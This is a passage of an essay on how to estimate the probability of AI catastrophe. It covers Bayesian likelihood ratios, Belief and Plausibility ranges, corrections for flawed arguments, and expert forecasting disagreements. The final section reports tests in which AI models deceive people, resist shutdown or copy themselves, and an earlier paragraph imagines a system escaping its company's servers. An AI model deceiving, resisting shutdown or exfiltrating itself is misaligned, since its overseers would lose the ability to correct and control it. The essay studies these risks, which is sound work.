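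Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and that difference is close to the question of how much verbal argument is worth.

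### Uncertainty is not safety

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen argues that people should worry less about AI because we don't know what its long-run effects will be. He recommends "radical agnosticism". Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press, he says, so we should consider every specific scenario for AI unlikely, including extinction.

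Scott Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, we would have no idea what it would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless. We also couldn't give "kill everyone" a 1% chance just by listing it among 100 things the aliens might want, because those things needn't be equally likely.

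Reference classes don't settle the matter either, because choosing between them takes an argument. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

Alexander is right that ignorance can't justify calling the risk "distant", but that claim was only part of Cowen's case for going ahead with AI. Cowen also expects large benefits, fears that China would otherwise take the lead, and thinks the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway. Alexander's own estimate of 33% doesn't come from a confirmed model either. He also proposes giving a 50% probability to any statement we know nothing about. That can't be a general rule, because three mutually exclusive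 outcomes can't each have a 50% chance.

Confident reassurance warrants the same doubt as confident alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay objected that if forecasts of this risk are unreliable, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader added that these policies should also help if it is high.

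Governments also can't wait for better probabilities, because doing nothing is itself a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws a comparison with the engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Those engineers had no large statistical trials. People who manage risks often have to derive rough probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments.

Even a poor numerical estimate is clearer than a word such as "negligible", and changes in the estimate can show what a person expected. If an AI system copied itself off a company's servers, one person might raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold while another hardly changed theirs, probably because the second person had already expected such an escape. This is a good reason to state probabilities, though it doesn't make them accurate.

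The differences between estimates may not matter much for some decisions. When the tournament's participants divided an imaginary $10,000 or 100 new researchers among several threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought the same policies were warranted whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. The size of the estimate matters more for measures with large downsides, such as stopping AI development.

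### Belief and Plausibility instead of one probability

The same probability can come from a lot of evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to show the difference. In a simple case, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence that a star will come up, which is 1/6 because you know of one star. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. You know of two blank sides, so it is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. If you guess that the unseen sides have the same proportion of stars as the seen ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

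AI experts could likewise divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. In Lohn's method, the probability of a catastrophe is the percentage for it divided by the sum of the percentages for and against it.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
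| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

Both experts would answer "25%" if asked for a probability. To tell them apart, Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The result of combining experts' opinions depends on whether their remaining probability reflects ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% Belief to a catastrophe. If they have no evidence against it and leave the rest unassigned, their combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of only 4%.

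Lohn concedes that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give strange and conflicting results, and that the experts would still be trying to quantify something unknowable. The larger difficulty is using the results to make a decision. A minister who hears that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% learns how little anyone knows, but still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

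### How far a good argument should move us

Bayes' rule shows how much a persuasive argument should change a probability. We multiply the odds we gave the conclusion before hearing the argument by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely we would be to come across such a good argument if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98, before hearing a persuasive argument that one will happen. If people are 3 times as likely to hear such an argument when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 98, or about 6%. If they are 10 times as likely, the odds become 20 to 98, or about 17%.

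| Chance of hearing such a good argument if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 17% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 6% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.2% |

The result depends almost entirely on the second column, how easily someone could make an equally persuasive argument if no catastrophe were coming. Cowen thinks it would be very easy, because destruction is simple to describe and it is hard to explain how a changed society would hold together. He therefore expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they talk. If he is right, that added pessimism is not evidence of danger. Someone who knows that a month of reading will double their estimate of the risk, whether or not the danger is real, should ignore the increase.

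The ratio is also low if many clever people have spent years looking for arguments on one side, because they will probably find a good one whether or not the claim is true. It is higher if the argument led to predictions that could easily have failed but came true. Two arguments that each have a ratio of 3 can together raise a probability of 2% to about 16%, but only if they are independent. If one restates the other, they raise it only to about 6%.

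With a confirmed model, we can calculate the ratio from its past predictions. If a weather model has predicted a storm before 80% of storms and 4% of calm days, its next storm warning has a ratio of 20. Nobody has calculated this ratio for arguments about new technologies. Researchers could do so by collecting old arguments that a technology would cause disaster, asking people who don't know the outcomes to rate how persuasive they are, and checking how often the persuasive ones were right. Until then, the conjunction fallacy is a reason to keep the ratio low for arguments that rely on a detailed story.

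The same reasoning applies to reassuring arguments. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. If we would be three times as likely to hear an argument this good in a safe world as in a dangerous one, hearing it should lower our probability of catastrophe from 6% back to 2%.

Extreme conclusions need very large likelihood ratios. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 90% takes a ratio of about 440, and lowering it from 2% to one in a million takes a ratio of about 20,000 in favour of safety. Verbal argument alone seems unlikely to justify either.

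The likelihood ratio also helps explain why the 2023 debate changed participants' estimates so little. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's 20%. Most participants had probably heard the main arguments before, and hearing them again should hardly move anyone. Their failure to change their estimates is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

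### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Very low estimates have a problem of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is really the chance of a disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

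Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance of a flaw and a disaster together is then one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure for the chance of disaster.

The flaw rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake at each step adds up to 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom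 noticed that the analysis treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction.

The formula lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. In the table, the risk is 5% if the argument is unsound.

| Risk if the argument is sound | 10% chance that it is unsound | 30% chance that it is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
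| 0.38% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |

The less we trust an argument, the closer our estimate should be to the one we would make without it. But that fallback estimate is also a judgment. If it were 0.1% instead of 5%, the estimates in the top row would be only 0.01% and 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong.

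Some forecasters may already have allowed for their own mistakes, so applying the formula to their estimates could count the same doubt twice. The formula is safest when applied to explicit calculations, including a sceptic's long chain of small probabilities.

Testing and independent arguments both reduce the correction. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave separate reasons why black holes would evaporate, why any that didn't would still be harmless, and why old stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. If one reason fails, the others may still hold. People who estimate the risk from AI mostly draw on the same few arguments, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent arguments would be.

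### What experiments can test now

Researchers can now test some parts of the case for catastrophe as well as argue about them. They can give an AI system a task and measure whether it deceives people, resists being shut down or copies itself to another computer. Lohn cites evidence that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and an analysis in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. But experts still don't know when a model would deceive people outside a test, how real crises will develop or how far leaders will follow an AI's advice.

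An experiment has an advantage over a story because its result can count for or against a claim. Suppose tests would have an 80% chance of showing AI systems resisting shutdown if a catastrophe were coming, and a 40% chance if it weren't. If we initially put the probability of catastrophe at 6%, seeing resistance would raise our estimate to about 11%, and not seeing it would lower our estimate to about 2%.

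One of the most useful questions that Rosenberg and colleagues identified is whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI has developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without any. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

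Part of the reason is that the groups already agree on much of what is easiest to measure. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and progress on many AI abilities would do little to settle their dispute. They disagree about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

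Experiments on current systems can partly test whether training produces unintended goals, and past incidents can show how quickly companies and governments react to small failures. But whether an AI far more capable than people could defeat all human defences is still a matter of argument. What researchers learn from today's AI may not hold for much stronger systems, just as a fishery model fitted at one stock size can fail at another. Alarming behaviour in a test might disappear with better training, and good behaviour might be misleading because the systems tested so far have had little chance of taking power if they tried.
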